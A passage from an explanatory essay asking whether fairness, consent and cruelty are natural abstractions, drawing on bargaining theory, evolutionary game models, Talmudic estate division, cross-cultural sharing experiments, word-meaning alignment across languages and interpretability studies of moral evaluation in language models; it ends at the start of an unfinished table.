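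Defenders of the common core can add that permission extracted by a threat doesn't count. That covers the knife case, which every modern law would treat the same way. But it brings back the question of which threats count, and a learner would find three different answers for Kevin's threat in the laws of New York, Delaware and France.

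## Fairness: one solution or several rival rules?

No calculation could show which legislature has drawn the limits of consent correctly. Calculation looks more promising for fairness, which often concerns quantities. If two people have to share 100 coins, we can list what we expect of a fair division and work out whether only one division fits the list. Mathematicians have found several lists that each fit only one division, but the division differs from list to list.

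### Nash's four requirements

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash analysed a situation in which two people would both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. He represented each possible agreement by its utility to each person, a number for how well it satisfies that person's preferences. He also needed to know what each would have if they failed to agree. His solution had to meet four requirements:

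1. Efficiency: no other possible agreement is better for one person without being worse for the other.
2. Symmetry: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility.
3. Scale invariance: the units in which we measure either person's utility make no difference.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become impossible but the solution is still possible, it remains the solution.

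Only one rule meets all four. It chooses the agreement that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u is a person's utility under the agreement and d is that person's utility without one. If both people value every coin equally and get nothing without a deal, the rule maximizes x(100 − x), which is largest when x is 50. Efficiency and symmetry are enough to give that answer. The other two requirements extend it to cases in which the people differ.

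Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 coins. Each coin is worth the same to Ann, but Ben is poor and the first few coins matter most to him, so his utility is the square root of the number he gets. Nash's rule maximizes (100 − y)√y, where y is Ben's share, and gives him only about 33 coins. This is a plausible prediction because Ben can't afford to risk losing the deal, but many people would call the result unfair for the same reason.

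The theory also can't distinguish a need from a taste. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked applicants to the Hebrew University how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith gets 50 from either fruit. 82% gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the rest, so that each man got 800 milligrams. When the same ratios described how much the men liked the taste, only 28% chose that division. The most popular answer was then to give Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which is the division Nash's rule selects in both versions.

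### How equal division might evolve

Nash's requirements don't explain why anybody would come to favour equal shares. The philosopher Brian Skyrms tried to explain this in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), with a model in which people repeatedly meet in pairs to divide a cake. Each demands a share without knowing what the other will demand, and if the demands exceed the cake, both get nothing. Modest players demand a third, fair players half and greedy players two-thirds. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, gives their average payoffs when they meet at random:

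- Modest: 1/3, since this demand is compatible with all the others.
- Greedy: 2/3 × the proportion of modest players.
- Fair: 1/2 × (1 − the proportion of greedy players).

Strategies spread when they do better than average, for instance because people copy success. If half the players are fair, a quarter modest and a quarter greedy, fair players average 0.375, modest ones 0.333 and greedy ones 0.167. The greedy players dwindle, and eventually everyone demands half. But a population that is half modest and half greedy stays that way, because both kinds earn 1/3 and a newcomer who demands half earns only 1/4.

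Whether a population gets stuck depends on where it starts. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, had players divide ten dimes and ran the process from 100,000 random starting points. In 62,209 runs, everyone ended up demanding five dimes. In another 27,469, the population settled into a mix of players demanding four and players demanding six. With larger or smaller units of money, 57% to 63% of runs reached equal division.

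The result is much stronger if players tend to meet their own kind. Skyrms raises the probability that a player meets someone with the same strategy from x, the strategy's share of the population, to

x + e(1 − x)

When e is 0.2, a population without fair players settles at five-eighths modest and three-eighths greedy, and both kinds again earn 1/3. A newcomer who demands half now earns 0.35, because a fifth of his meetings are with other fair players. Fair players therefore spread from any starting point that includes some of them.

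Bargaining with neighbours has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each bargained with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. A player who demands six dimes at the edge of a patch of fair players can earn at most 30 from his eight neighbours, because he gets nothing from the fair ones. The fair players next to him earn 35. When the researchers replaced each player's neighbours with random strangers every generation, the share of runs reaching equal division fell to just under 70%.

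D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced Skyrms's original results in a finite population but questioned his assumption that players tend to meet others who use the same strategy. A greedy player does best against modest ones, so he has reason to seek them out and avoid other greedy players. They also doubt that a tendency to demand half a cake has much to do with a *concept* of justice. Skyrms claims only that the model may be the beginning of an explanation.

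Alexander and Skyrms's model also covers only the easiest case, in which neither person is needier or more entitled than the other. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, reviews models in which players belong to visible groups, such as greens and yellows, and can treat the two groups differently. Suppose the greens always demand seven out of ten from the yellows. A yellow who asks for five gets nothing, so he keeps asking for three. In a population without groups, equal division has an advantage because it is the only arrangement in which no pair wastes anything. Once people can use colour to decide who gets more, unequal arrangements waste nothing either. In simulations by Axtell and colleagues, two groups reached equal division most often but regularly settled on an unequal one.

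O'Connor's argument shows that we shouldn't expect societies to become fair by themselves. It is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the yellows may understand that they are getting less for no good reason. Still, a learner that watched how these populations divide things would find several stable patterns, and couldn't tell from the yellows' demands that they objected.

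### Choosing partners and changing places

People can often choose whom they work with. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) argues that this explains why humans care about sharing the benefits of cooperation impartially. Someone who offered less than others would find no partners, and partners would exploit someone who offered more.

This account predicts equal shares only between equally productive partners. Suppose two good fishermen catch 40 fish together, two poor ones catch 20, and a mixed pair catches 30. A good fisherman can get 20 fish by working with another good one, so he won't join a poor one for less. That leaves ten for the poor fisherman, the same as he would get with another poor one. Competition has made their shares proportional to productivity. Consistent with this, Baumard and colleagues report that effort and talent influence how people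 divide things in experiments.

It is harder to explain why people give more to those who need more. A fisherman with a broken arm has nothing to offer a partner, yet his neighbours may think it unfair to let him go hungry. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, supports the general approach but thinks that putting needy people's welfare before merit is an essential part of human fairness.

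The economist Ken Binmore expects some parts of fairness to be universal and others to vary between societies. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he argues that societies have many stable ways of living together and need some method of choosing one. He thinks evolution gave all humans the same method, similar to a thought experiment of John Rawls, in which we ask what we would agree to if we didn't know which of the people involved we would be. To answer, we have to compare one person's gains with another's, and Binmore thinks cultural evolution gives different societies different standards for that comparison.

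We can apply a simplified version of his idea to the forty coins. A society that counts everyone's coins alike will balance the two gains at 20 each. One that counts a servant's coin as equal to three of his master's will balance them by giving the master 30 and the servant 10. Both use the same procedure, so an outsider who had studied only one society could recognize what the other was doing but couldn't predict how it would split the coins. The evidence that humans have such a procedure by nature is indirect. Binmore compares the procedure to the deep grammar that some linguists think all languages share.

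### One estate and three rules

To see how far a shared idea of fairness could settle a dispute, suppose a man dies leaving 100 coins and owing 100 to one creditor and 50 to another.

| Rule | Creditor owed 100 | Creditor owed 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Constrained equal awards | 50 | 50 |
| Contested garment | 75 | 25 |

Proportional division pays each creditor the same fraction of what they are owed, here two-thirds, since the debts total 150 and the estate is worth 100. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, explain the rationale as treating every dollar of debt the same, whoever is owed it. Unlike the constrained equal awards rule, proportional division also gives creditors no reason to split their claims. If the larger creditor gave half her claim to her sister, constrained equal awards would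 pay each of the three claimants 33.3, and the sisters would have 66.7 between them instead of 50.

The constrained equal awards rule gives the same amount to each creditor, rather than to each dollar of debt, except that nobody gets more than they are owed. Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher and jurist, adopted it as law. One argument for it is that a debt larger than the whole estate shouldn't count for more than the estate, since nobody can get more than there is. If an estate of 100 coins faced debts of 50 and 1,000, proportional division would leave the smaller creditor with less than five coins, while equal awards would give him 50. The rule also pays a small debt in full whenever the estate could pay every creditor that much.

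The third rule comes from a passage in the Talmud about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, so they are disputing only the other half, which they split equally. Likewise, the creditor owed 50 concedes 50 of the estate, the other concedes nothing, and they share the remaining 50. Some authorities objected that the garment is a different problem, because the two claims to it can't both be valid, whereas both debts are.

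We can also derive 75 and 25 from three general principles. The first is that it shouldn't matter whether we divide the money there is or the money that is missing. Here 50 is missing, so we can divide a loss of 50 between creditors who could lose up to 100 and up to 50. The second is that a claim larger than the amount being divided counts only up to that amount, so each creditor's possible loss is at most 50. The third is that people in equal positions get equal treatment, so each creditor loses 25.

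These three rules correspond to different choices in Nash's theory, as Dagan and Volij (1993) explored. Suppose the debts limit what each creditor can receive, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Nash's solution is then 50 each, which the limits allow. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of requirements also leads to a single solution. Rachmilevitch explains that the two sets differ in one axiom, with monotonicity replacing independence. Roughly, monotonicity means that if the possible agreements improve for one person, that person shouldn't end up worse off. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get, which is 66.7 and 33.3 here. Nash's solution gives 75 and 25 if each creditor instead starts with what the other concedes.

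So mathematics doesn't settle the dispute between the creditors. In *The Three Musketeers*, Villar and Herrero (2000) compare these rules and a fourth by their axioms, and try to clarify which situations each one suits. People's preferences also vary with the situation. Gächter and Riedl (2006) found that people who judged such disputes from outside favoured proportional division, while people who had to negotiate reached agreements closer to equal awards.

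A learner could still identify a community's rule from its verdicts, provided it saw the right cases. If two creditors are owed the same amount, all three rules divide the estate equally, so the learner couldn't tell the rules apart from such cases, however many it saw. The estate of 100 distinguishes the three rules from one another, but dividing the loss equally would give 75 and 25, just as the contested-garment rule does. An estate of 60 would distinguish these two, because dividing the loss equally would give 55 and 5, while the contested-garment rule would give 35 and 25.

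Another passage in the Talmud shows that verdicts can follow a single rule even when they seem to have no pattern. Three creditors are owed 100, 200 and 300. An estate of 100 is divided equally, one of 200 is divided into 50, 75 and 75, and one of 300 into 50, 100 and 150. The first division looks equal, the third looks proportional, and the second puzzled commentators for centuries. Aumann and Maschler showed that one rule produces all three. Under it, any two creditors divide their combined share as the contested-garment rule requires. When the estate is 200, the first two creditors get 125 together. The creditor owed 100 concedes 25 of this to the other, and they split the remaining 100 equally, so they get 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler found the rule using modern game theory, but they think the rabbis could have reached it by simpler reasoning.

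### Offers in fifteen societies

Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2005) tested how people divide money in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. Both keep their shares if the second player accepts, and both get nothing if he refuses. Players stayed anonymous and played once, for stakes worth about a day's wages or more.

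Students in industrial societies typically offer between 40% and 50%. In the fifteen societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga refused only one of 21 offers, although many were very low. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates a burdensome obligation. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets or depended more on cooperation outside the family.

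Offers are an imperfect measure of what people think is fair. Suppose a selfish player has 100 coins and expects others to refuse half of offers of 20 but no offers of 40. Offering 20 would leave him with 40 on average, while offering 40 would leave him with 60, so he will offer 40 even if he doesn't care about fairness. Henrich and colleagues (2010) therefore included a version in which the second player couldn't refuse. People who bought more of their food in markets still gave more.

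These differences needn't mean that people have different ideas of fairness. Baumard and colleagues argue that how people divide the money depends partly on what rights they think each player has to it. If one player thinks the money belongs to him and another thinks it belongs to both of them, they may make different offers while agreeing that people should respect ownership. This interpretation is reasonable, but a learner would still need to find out what each society thinks makes something yours.

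### What children refuse

Blake and colleagues (2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair decided whether to accept a division of sweets or make both go without. Some deciders faced unequal divisions that gave them one sweet and the other child four, while others faced the reverse. The researchers compared how often children refused these divisions with how often they refused equal ones.

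By middle childhood, children in all seven societies had come to refuse getting less than the other child. Only those in Canada, the United States and Uganda also came to refuse getting more, and they did so later. Objecting to getting less therefore seems much more widespread than objecting to getting more.

The comparison isn't quite even, because a child gives up one sweet to refuse the smaller share and four to refuse the larger one. Refusing the smaller share may also have little to do with fairness. McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014) found that children were more likely to refuse when doing so deprived the other child of an advantage, which suggests some of them acted out of spite. A concept of fairness should apply to other people's complaints as well as one's own, so refusals of larger shares are better evidence for it, and those are the refusals that vary.

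*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) compared how much merit affects the way children in three societies share rewards. Children aged 4 to 11 worked in pairs in which one child contributed more to the result. German children divided the rewards almost exactly in proportion to their contributions. Children of the Samburu, Kenyan herders among whom older men hold authority, ignored contributions. Children of the ≠Akhoe Haiǁom of Namibia, who traditionally hunt and gather, shared more equally than the other two groups and took contributions into account only slightly.

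Samburu children may still understand merit. Liénard and colleagues (2013) found that young children of the Turkana, another group of Kenyan herders, took contributions into account when dividing rewards between other people. Sharing with a partner sitting next to you may raise other concerns, such as friendship or rank. Together, the two studies suggest that the idea of rewarding contribution is widely available, but that societies differ in when they expect people to act on it.

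House and colleagues (2020) found evidence of how children acquire such expectations. In eight societies, people's judgments about the right way to share predicted how adults in the same society behaved. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly in all eight, and their sharing began to differ between societies in middle childhood, around when they became more responsive to norms. The children seem to have used a similar ability to learn different local rules.

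### Equality and proportionality in adults

People within one country also follow different rules. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) asked representative samples of Americans and Norwegians whether to redistribute money between two workers. One worker had earned all of it, either by luck or by being more productive. In each country, about 40% of participants split the money equally when luck had decided the earnings but not when productivity had. More than twice as many Norwegians as Americans split it equally in both cases, and Americans were more likely to redistribute nothing in either case.

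The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure what people consider morally important, originally had a single scale for fairness. Atari and colleagues (2023) revised it using data from 25 populations and replaced that scale with separate ones for equality and proportionality. A typical equality item is that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and a typical proportionality item is that harder workers should end up with more. In a study of 3,902 people in 19 populations, the revised questionnaire worked reasonably well across cultures, with equality and proportionality as distinct factors. The results don't show that these are separate concepts, because they could be rival conceptions of fairness in Dworkin's sense. But "cares about fairness" is a poor summary of a person's answers, because support for equal pay is a poor predictor of whether someone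 thinks harder workers should end up with more.

### The English word "fair"

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka doubts that we should describe all this research in terms of fairness. In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), she argues that "fair" has no exact equivalent even in most other European languages, and that German speakers borrowed it from English for this reason. She ties the word to an English-speaking ideal in which people pursue their own aims together, under rules that everyone can accept and that limit what they may do to one another. "Just", by contrast, typically applies to the decisions of somebody with authority, such as a judge. An English-speaking researcher who reports that children in Senegal care about fairness may be attributing to them an idea from her own language.

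However, a concept can exist without a word. English speakers could enjoy a rival's humiliation before they borrowed "Schadenfreude", and Blake and colleagues' experiment recorded participants' choices about sweets rather than what they said about them. The German borrowing of "fair" is also ambiguous. It may mean that Germans lacked the concept, or that they recognized it as soon as they met a convenient word for it.

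This reply shows that Wierzbicka's evidence isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that people everywhere have the concept English speakers express with "fair". A child who refuses one sweet when another child gets four might think the division breaks a rule or insults her, or she might just want to win. We would need to know whether she objects when a stranger gets the smaller share, and whether she drops her objection if she learns the other child did more work. Large-scale comparisons of word meanings can help with the separate question of how unusual "fair" is.

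### What looks shared

The best candidate for a natural abstraction here is the idea that people in the same position should get the same. Nash required it, the three estate rules all satisfy it, and a population of Skyrms's fair players conforms to it. It is also useful for prediction, since people who get less than others in the same position often refuse to cooperate, even when refusing leaves them worse off. The idea that someone who contributes more may deserve more is probably widespread too, and many kinds of agent would have reason to discover it because they need to attract partners.

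But societies, and people within them, disagree about which differences between people should affect what each gets, how much a difference should count, and whether to compare awards, losses or fractions. A German child may think that work counts, for example, while a Samburu child may not. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "just" would lead us to expect roughly this, since it leaves open which property makes a distribution good. A learner would have to find out from each society how it settles these questions.

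If Dworkin was right, knowing the local rule isn't the same as knowing what is fair. A woman may be able to predict every decision her village's elders will make about inheritance and still say the rule is unfair to daughters, because she denies that the difference between a daughter and a son should count. Nash's symmetry requirement can't settle the argument, because it applies only after we have decided whose positions are the same.

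## Do languages and language models converge on these concepts?

The elders' word for a fair inheritance may not match the English word "fair" exactly, but few words match their translations exactly. We can't infer much about fairness from a mismatch until we know how closely the words for dogs and water match across languages.

### How closely ordinary words match

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers a program assigns to words so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. To compare an English word with its Danish translation, they found the English word's 100 closest neighbours, translated these into Danish, and measured how well the neighbours' closeness to the word in English correlated with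 their closeness in Danish. They then repeated this starting from the Danish word. The alignment score is the average of the two correlations, so a perfect match scores 1.

"Tuesday" and the Danish "tirsdag" match very well, since both are closest to the words for the other weekdays. "Beautiful" and the French "beau" match badly because the closest neighbours of "beau" include the French words for brother and father, presumably because "beau-frère" and "beau-père" mean brother-in-law and father-in-law. English and French speakers may still find the same things beautiful, so a low score can be due to an accident of vocabulary.

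| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| The best-matched words for numbers, times and relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| English words compared with themselves in a different set of texts | 0.53 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

English scores only 0.53 when compared with itself, so 0.37 for "dog" is fairly good. But words for physical things matched no better overall than abstract words. The best-matched words belong to tightly organized systems, such as the calendar. The seven-day week exists only because people keep using it, so words for social kinds can match extremely well when many societies have adopted the same practice.

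The domain that Thompson and colleagues call "emotions and values" ranked 15th of 21. It scored below animals and the body, but above clothing, farming and things in the house. By this measure, evaluative words may match across languages at least as well as words for furniture. But the domain mixes feelings with values, and Thompson and colleagues don't discuss cruelty, consent or fairness. They assigned meanings to domains with the help of Concepticon, an online catalogue for comparing word lists. Three of its 24 fields are missing from the study, including law, where we might expect to find "consent".

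Meanings also matched better between languages whose speakers had similar cultures. This effect was among the strongest for words about food, time and animals, but wasn't clear for words about emotion. So a category isn't necessarily cultural just because culture influences how people use the word for it. For example, what people say about dogs depends on whether they herd sheep with them, but dogs aren't a social kind.

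In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) found that concrete words match better across languages than abstract ones. They had predicted this, giving "food" and "body" as examples of concrete domains and "injustice" and "democracy" as examples of abstract ones. They used about 10,000 words in 35 languages. They think their result differs from that of Thompson and colleagues because they compared each word with all the others instead of only its closest neighbours.

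Their main finding is that small clusters of words are similar across languages, but the relationships between clusters vary. For example, languages tend to group "earth" with "sun" and "sacred" with "deity", but they vary in how close the astronomical words are to the religious ones. "Cruel" could follow the same pattern. Speakers of two languages might both associate it closely with pain and mercilessness, while speakers of only one associate it with punishment.

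These methods compare the contexts in which words appear, not the cases people apply them to. The valley and the coast disagree about 28 acts in 100, but their words for cruelty could match almost perfectly if both speak of cruel masters and cruel jokes. Two communities could also agree about every act and still talk about cruelty in different contexts. To test Wierzbicka's claim that "fair" has no exact equivalent, we would therefore also need people's judgments of particular divisions.

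### Emotion words

Another method is to study which meanings share a word. Hungarian "hét", for instance, means both "seven" and "week". If many languages use one word for two emotions, their speakers probably see the emotions as related. Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, applied this method to 2,474 languages. The pattern of shared words varied significantly between language families, and nearby families had more similar patterns. But every family distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body.

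This suggests that people everywhere distinguish good feelings from bad ones, even where they divide the bad ones differently. Cruelty depends on that distinction, since the victim's state has to be bad for the victim. It also depends on a judgement about the agent, which doesn't follow from whether a feeling is pleasant. We blame a sadist for feeling delight but don't blame anyone for feeling grief. The method is also fairly crude. Thompson and colleagues found that a measure based on shared words explained far less of the variation in people's ratings of Dutch and English translations than their own measure did.

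Even if all languages shared exactly the same ethical concepts, that would not be enough to show that the concepts are natural abstractions, because all the speakers are human. AI models might seem to provide more independent evidence.

### Do AI models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different tasks are coming to represent the world in the same way. They thought the networks were approaching a statistical model of the reality that produces both pictures and text.

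One of their tests compared models that process images with models that process text. They gave one model a set of pictures and the other the captions, and found each item's k nearest neighbours according to each model. The agreement for an item x is

overlap(x) = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

where N_A(x) is the set of neighbours in model A and N_B(x) the set in model B. If each model picks ten neighbours from about 1,000 items, two unrelated models will overlap by about 0.01. Better language models overlapped more with image models, although the language models had been trained only on text. But the best scores were only about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left it open whether that is a lot or a little.

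Later tests gave mixed results. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate one text model's embeddings into another's without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the models shared no structure. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise merely because the networks are larger. After they corrected for size, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Lewis and colleagues found a similar pattern in human languages.

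A common objection is that the models converge because people made all their training data. People took the photographs, usually of things that interested them and at a scale they could see. Adding satellite images and medical scans widens the sample, but people designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them. The objection is weaker when we can work out independently why a learner would find a feature useful. For example, many vision networks learn to detect edges, and we can show mathematically that edges are an efficient way to summarize an image, but we have no such derivation for cruelty.

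Shared data is a bigger problem for ethical concepts than for the concept of a dog. A camera records a dog's shape regardless of what the photographer thinks of dogs, but the text that language models learn from already contains people's verdicts about cruelty. Two models may therefore agree only because both have learned to reproduce those verdicts.

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave models from eight companies five classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem. The models' answers were broadly similar and generally stressed preventing harm and being fair. Neuman and colleagues expect the models' training texts to overlap substantially, and they couldn't separate the effects of those texts from those of later training as assistants. The models also recognized the dilemmas, which people have discussed in print for decades.

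We can estimate how much eight such witnesses are worth. If we average the reports of n witnesses whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, the average is about as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent witnesses. With eight models and a correlation of 0.9, that is about 1.1. The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, but when models share most of their training text, adding another model adds little evidence about what a different kind of mind would find.

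### Value concepts in sixteen languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, looked inside models for seven "value concepts", including fairness, harmfulness and commonsense morality. For each concept, they collected pairs of contrasting texts, such as a request for help with making breakfast and a request for help with making a bomb. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector. The concept's vector is the average difference between the two members of a pair:

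v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

They then tested v on new pairs by checking whether v · r₊ was greater than v · r₋, which would be true half the time by chance. Even the smallest model's accuracy, averaged across the seven concepts, exceeded 65% in the languages it was trained on. One of the larger models exceeded 81% in ten of its twelve training languages. The vectors for a given concept weren't always similar across languages, and in a model trained mostly on English, the English vectors were relatively separate from the rest.

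This is good evidence that models of that period could carry value distinctions across languages, but weak evidence about whether the speakers of those languages share the concepts. Xu and colleagues produced the texts in the other fifteen languages by running English ones through Google Translate, so the judgments paired with the Swahili texts, for example, came from English speakers. They leave differences between cultures to later work. They also measured fairness with sentences about social stereotypes, which don't test how a model would divide an estate between two creditors.

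### What does a "moral" component respond to?

A part of a model that responds differently to theft and to gardening may not be specific to morality, because it might respond to bad manners in the same way as to theft. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that most earlier studies can't rule this out because those studies compared moral sentences only with immoral or neutral ones. Only one of the studies they cite, by Yu and colleagues (2026), compared moral content with another kind of norm.

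Liga and colleagues studied 14 fairly small models from three families, with one to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and added up the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", and 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". The sentence's score is the approving total minus the disapproving total. They also scored a better version, in which somebody comforts the child. The difference between the two scores measures how much more probability shifts towards approving words, relative to disapproving ones, in the better version.

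They then looked for the attention heads that produce this preference. An attention head is a small part of a model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model on the sentence about mocking, replaced one head's output with its output from the sentence about comforting, and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this for every head, using 73 pairs of moral sentences, and selected ten heads in each model that seemed to respond especially to moral content.

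There were three possible explanations for what these heads were doing. They might respond to moral content, to evaluation by any standard, or just to the word "morally". To find out which, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs of several kinds:

- Moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking the child.
- Pairs that involve another norm, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip, or greeting or avoiding the host at a party.
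- Descriptive pairs in which nobody's conduct is at issue, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed with the intended category, and showed each pair to the models with and without the word "morally". Before running the models on the new pairs, they wrote down their main hypotheses and how they would interpret each result.

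For each pair, they calculated the ten selected heads' share of the total effect of all heads. A ratio of 1 in the table means the ten heads were equally important for both kinds of pair.

| Comparison of the ten heads' share | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs ÷ pairs about other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moral pairs ÷ descriptive pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Pairs about other norms ÷ descriptive pairs about things | 1.19 | 1.21 |
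| Pairs about other norms ÷ descriptive pairs about people | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The heads were as important for forgetting a tent as for mocking a child, so they weren't specific to morality. The last row compares pairs about norms with pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads responded similarly to both kinds of pair, so they seem to be part of a general mechanism for sorting good from bad.

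The models did depend on these ten heads. On 400 moral scenarios from an existing set, disabling them removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3%. The result was less clear when models chose between two options labelled A and B, because disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling any of the random sets in only about half of the models.

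Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal state. Many of the features that had looked moral mostly detected the word "morally". When the prompt ended with that word, they responded to descriptive phrases, such as the one about the harvest, 70 to 99% as strongly as to moral phrases. Without the word, they barely responded.

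The models did have information about which standard was relevant. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", the models 81 to 92% of the time favoured the standard that the human raters had chosen, compared with 20% for guessing. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that carried this information weakened the moral preference by 2 to 11% and affected the other preferences less or not at all.

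This arrangement resembles separability, because the models have a general way of distinguishing good from bad and separate information about the kind of standard involved. But the experiment measured how models apply thin words such as "right" and "wrong", not how they classify an act as cruel. Elstein and Hurka would expect a general evaluation to contribute to that classification, and these results are compatible with their view. The moral pairs covered harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, with no separate results for fairness or consent. All the pairs were short English phrases, and larger models may work differently.

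### Is a language model an outsider?

If a language model applied "cruel" to new cases as well as people do, its success would be consistent with both McDowell's view and his critics'. A critic could say that the model cares about nobody, so a learner must be able to find the pattern without sharing the evaluation. A defender could reply that the model learned the evaluations from the writing of people who hold them and used these to sort the acts.

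A language model has more to go on than McDowell's outsider, because human writing includes apologies, novels told from the victim's point of view, and the reasons for verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. The model doesn't have to care about victims to avoid being an outsider, since it only has to enter into the evaluation in imagination. It is unclear whether predicting evaluations very accurately counts as entering into them.

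Liga and colleagues' results somewhat favour the defender's account. The general mechanism for sorting good from bad was active even when the prompt ended in a plain "is" and didn't ask for an evaluation. It also looked much the same in models trained only to predict text as in versions trained further to follow instructions, so the models probably learned it from human writing and not from training in good behaviour. Such a model already has a good deal of evaluation in place when it processes the word "cruel".

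Researchers could test whether the model uses that evaluation by disabling the mechanism and asking the model to sort acts into cruel and not cruel, and then into painful and not painful. If it got much worse at "cruel" but not at "painful", the evaluation would be helping it decide which acts are cruel. If it stayed good at both, it would be relying almost entirely on the description. Researchers would have to disable more than those ten heads, because removing them took away only about a quarter of the preference.

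Research in this area hasn't always distinguished an outsider's report ("people here call this cruel") from an insider's verdict ("this is cruel"). In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality and language technology. They list eleven whose stated aim was descriptive or applied but whose models produced moral judgements about new situations. A well-known example is Delphi, a system trained on people's judgements that answered moral questions from the public. Only 33 of the 92 papers specified which language they studied, and about three-quarters of those used English, so even the reports are mostly about English speakers.

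### A better test

To test whether an outsider could see the pattern, we would need a learner that hasn't read our verdicts. We could train it on records of what people and animals do, what happens to their bodies and how they behave afterwards, with evaluative words and moral discussion removed. We would then show it the valley's verdicts on some acts and ask it to predict the verdicts on others.

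People who write the records could bias them by choosing which details to include. Someone who describes a beating and mentions that the boy was crying, but not that the walls were green, has already selected the details relevant to cruelty. Video would reduce this problem. If the records are written, the writers shouldn't know which concept the researchers are studying.

The new cases should also be of new kinds. A learner that has seen a hundred cases of people kicking dogs may classify the next one correctly without having the concept. We could hold back every case that involves punishment, or every case that involves animals, and test only on those.

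To interpret the score, we have to know how well insiders do. Suppose half the acts are cruel by the valley's standards and a typical valley resident predicts the valley's verdict 95% of the time. A learner that is right 86% of the time has covered 80% of the distance between guessing and an insider:

(0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.80

We could then compare this with a physical category with unclear boundaries, such as "tree", by showing the learner unnamed plants and asking which ones people call trees. If it failed at both tasks, the learner or the records might be inadequate. If it succeeded with trees and failed with cruelty, the difficulty would more likely come from the concept of cruelty.

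The number of verdicts the learner needs is as important as its final score. A learner that has already formed the concept only has to find out which of its concepts the word "cruel" refers to. If it has 1,000 equally likely candidates, that takes about ten bits. A yes-or-no verdict that is right 90% of the time supplies at most about 0.53 bits, so the learner would need at least 19 verdicts. A learner that needed many thousands would more likely be building the concept from the verdicts, as it would for an invented category that grouped twenty unrelated kinds of act.

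Finally, we would test the learner on the coast. The two communities agree on 72 acts in 100, so a perfect grasp of the valley's concept would give 72% accuracy there. We could then add verdicts from the coast and see how many the learner needs to become as accurate there as it is in the valley. A few should be enough if the communities share a pattern and differ only in how much suffering they tolerate, but it might need about as many as it did in the valley if their concepts are quite different.

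| Result for "cruel" | The view it would favour |
|---|---|
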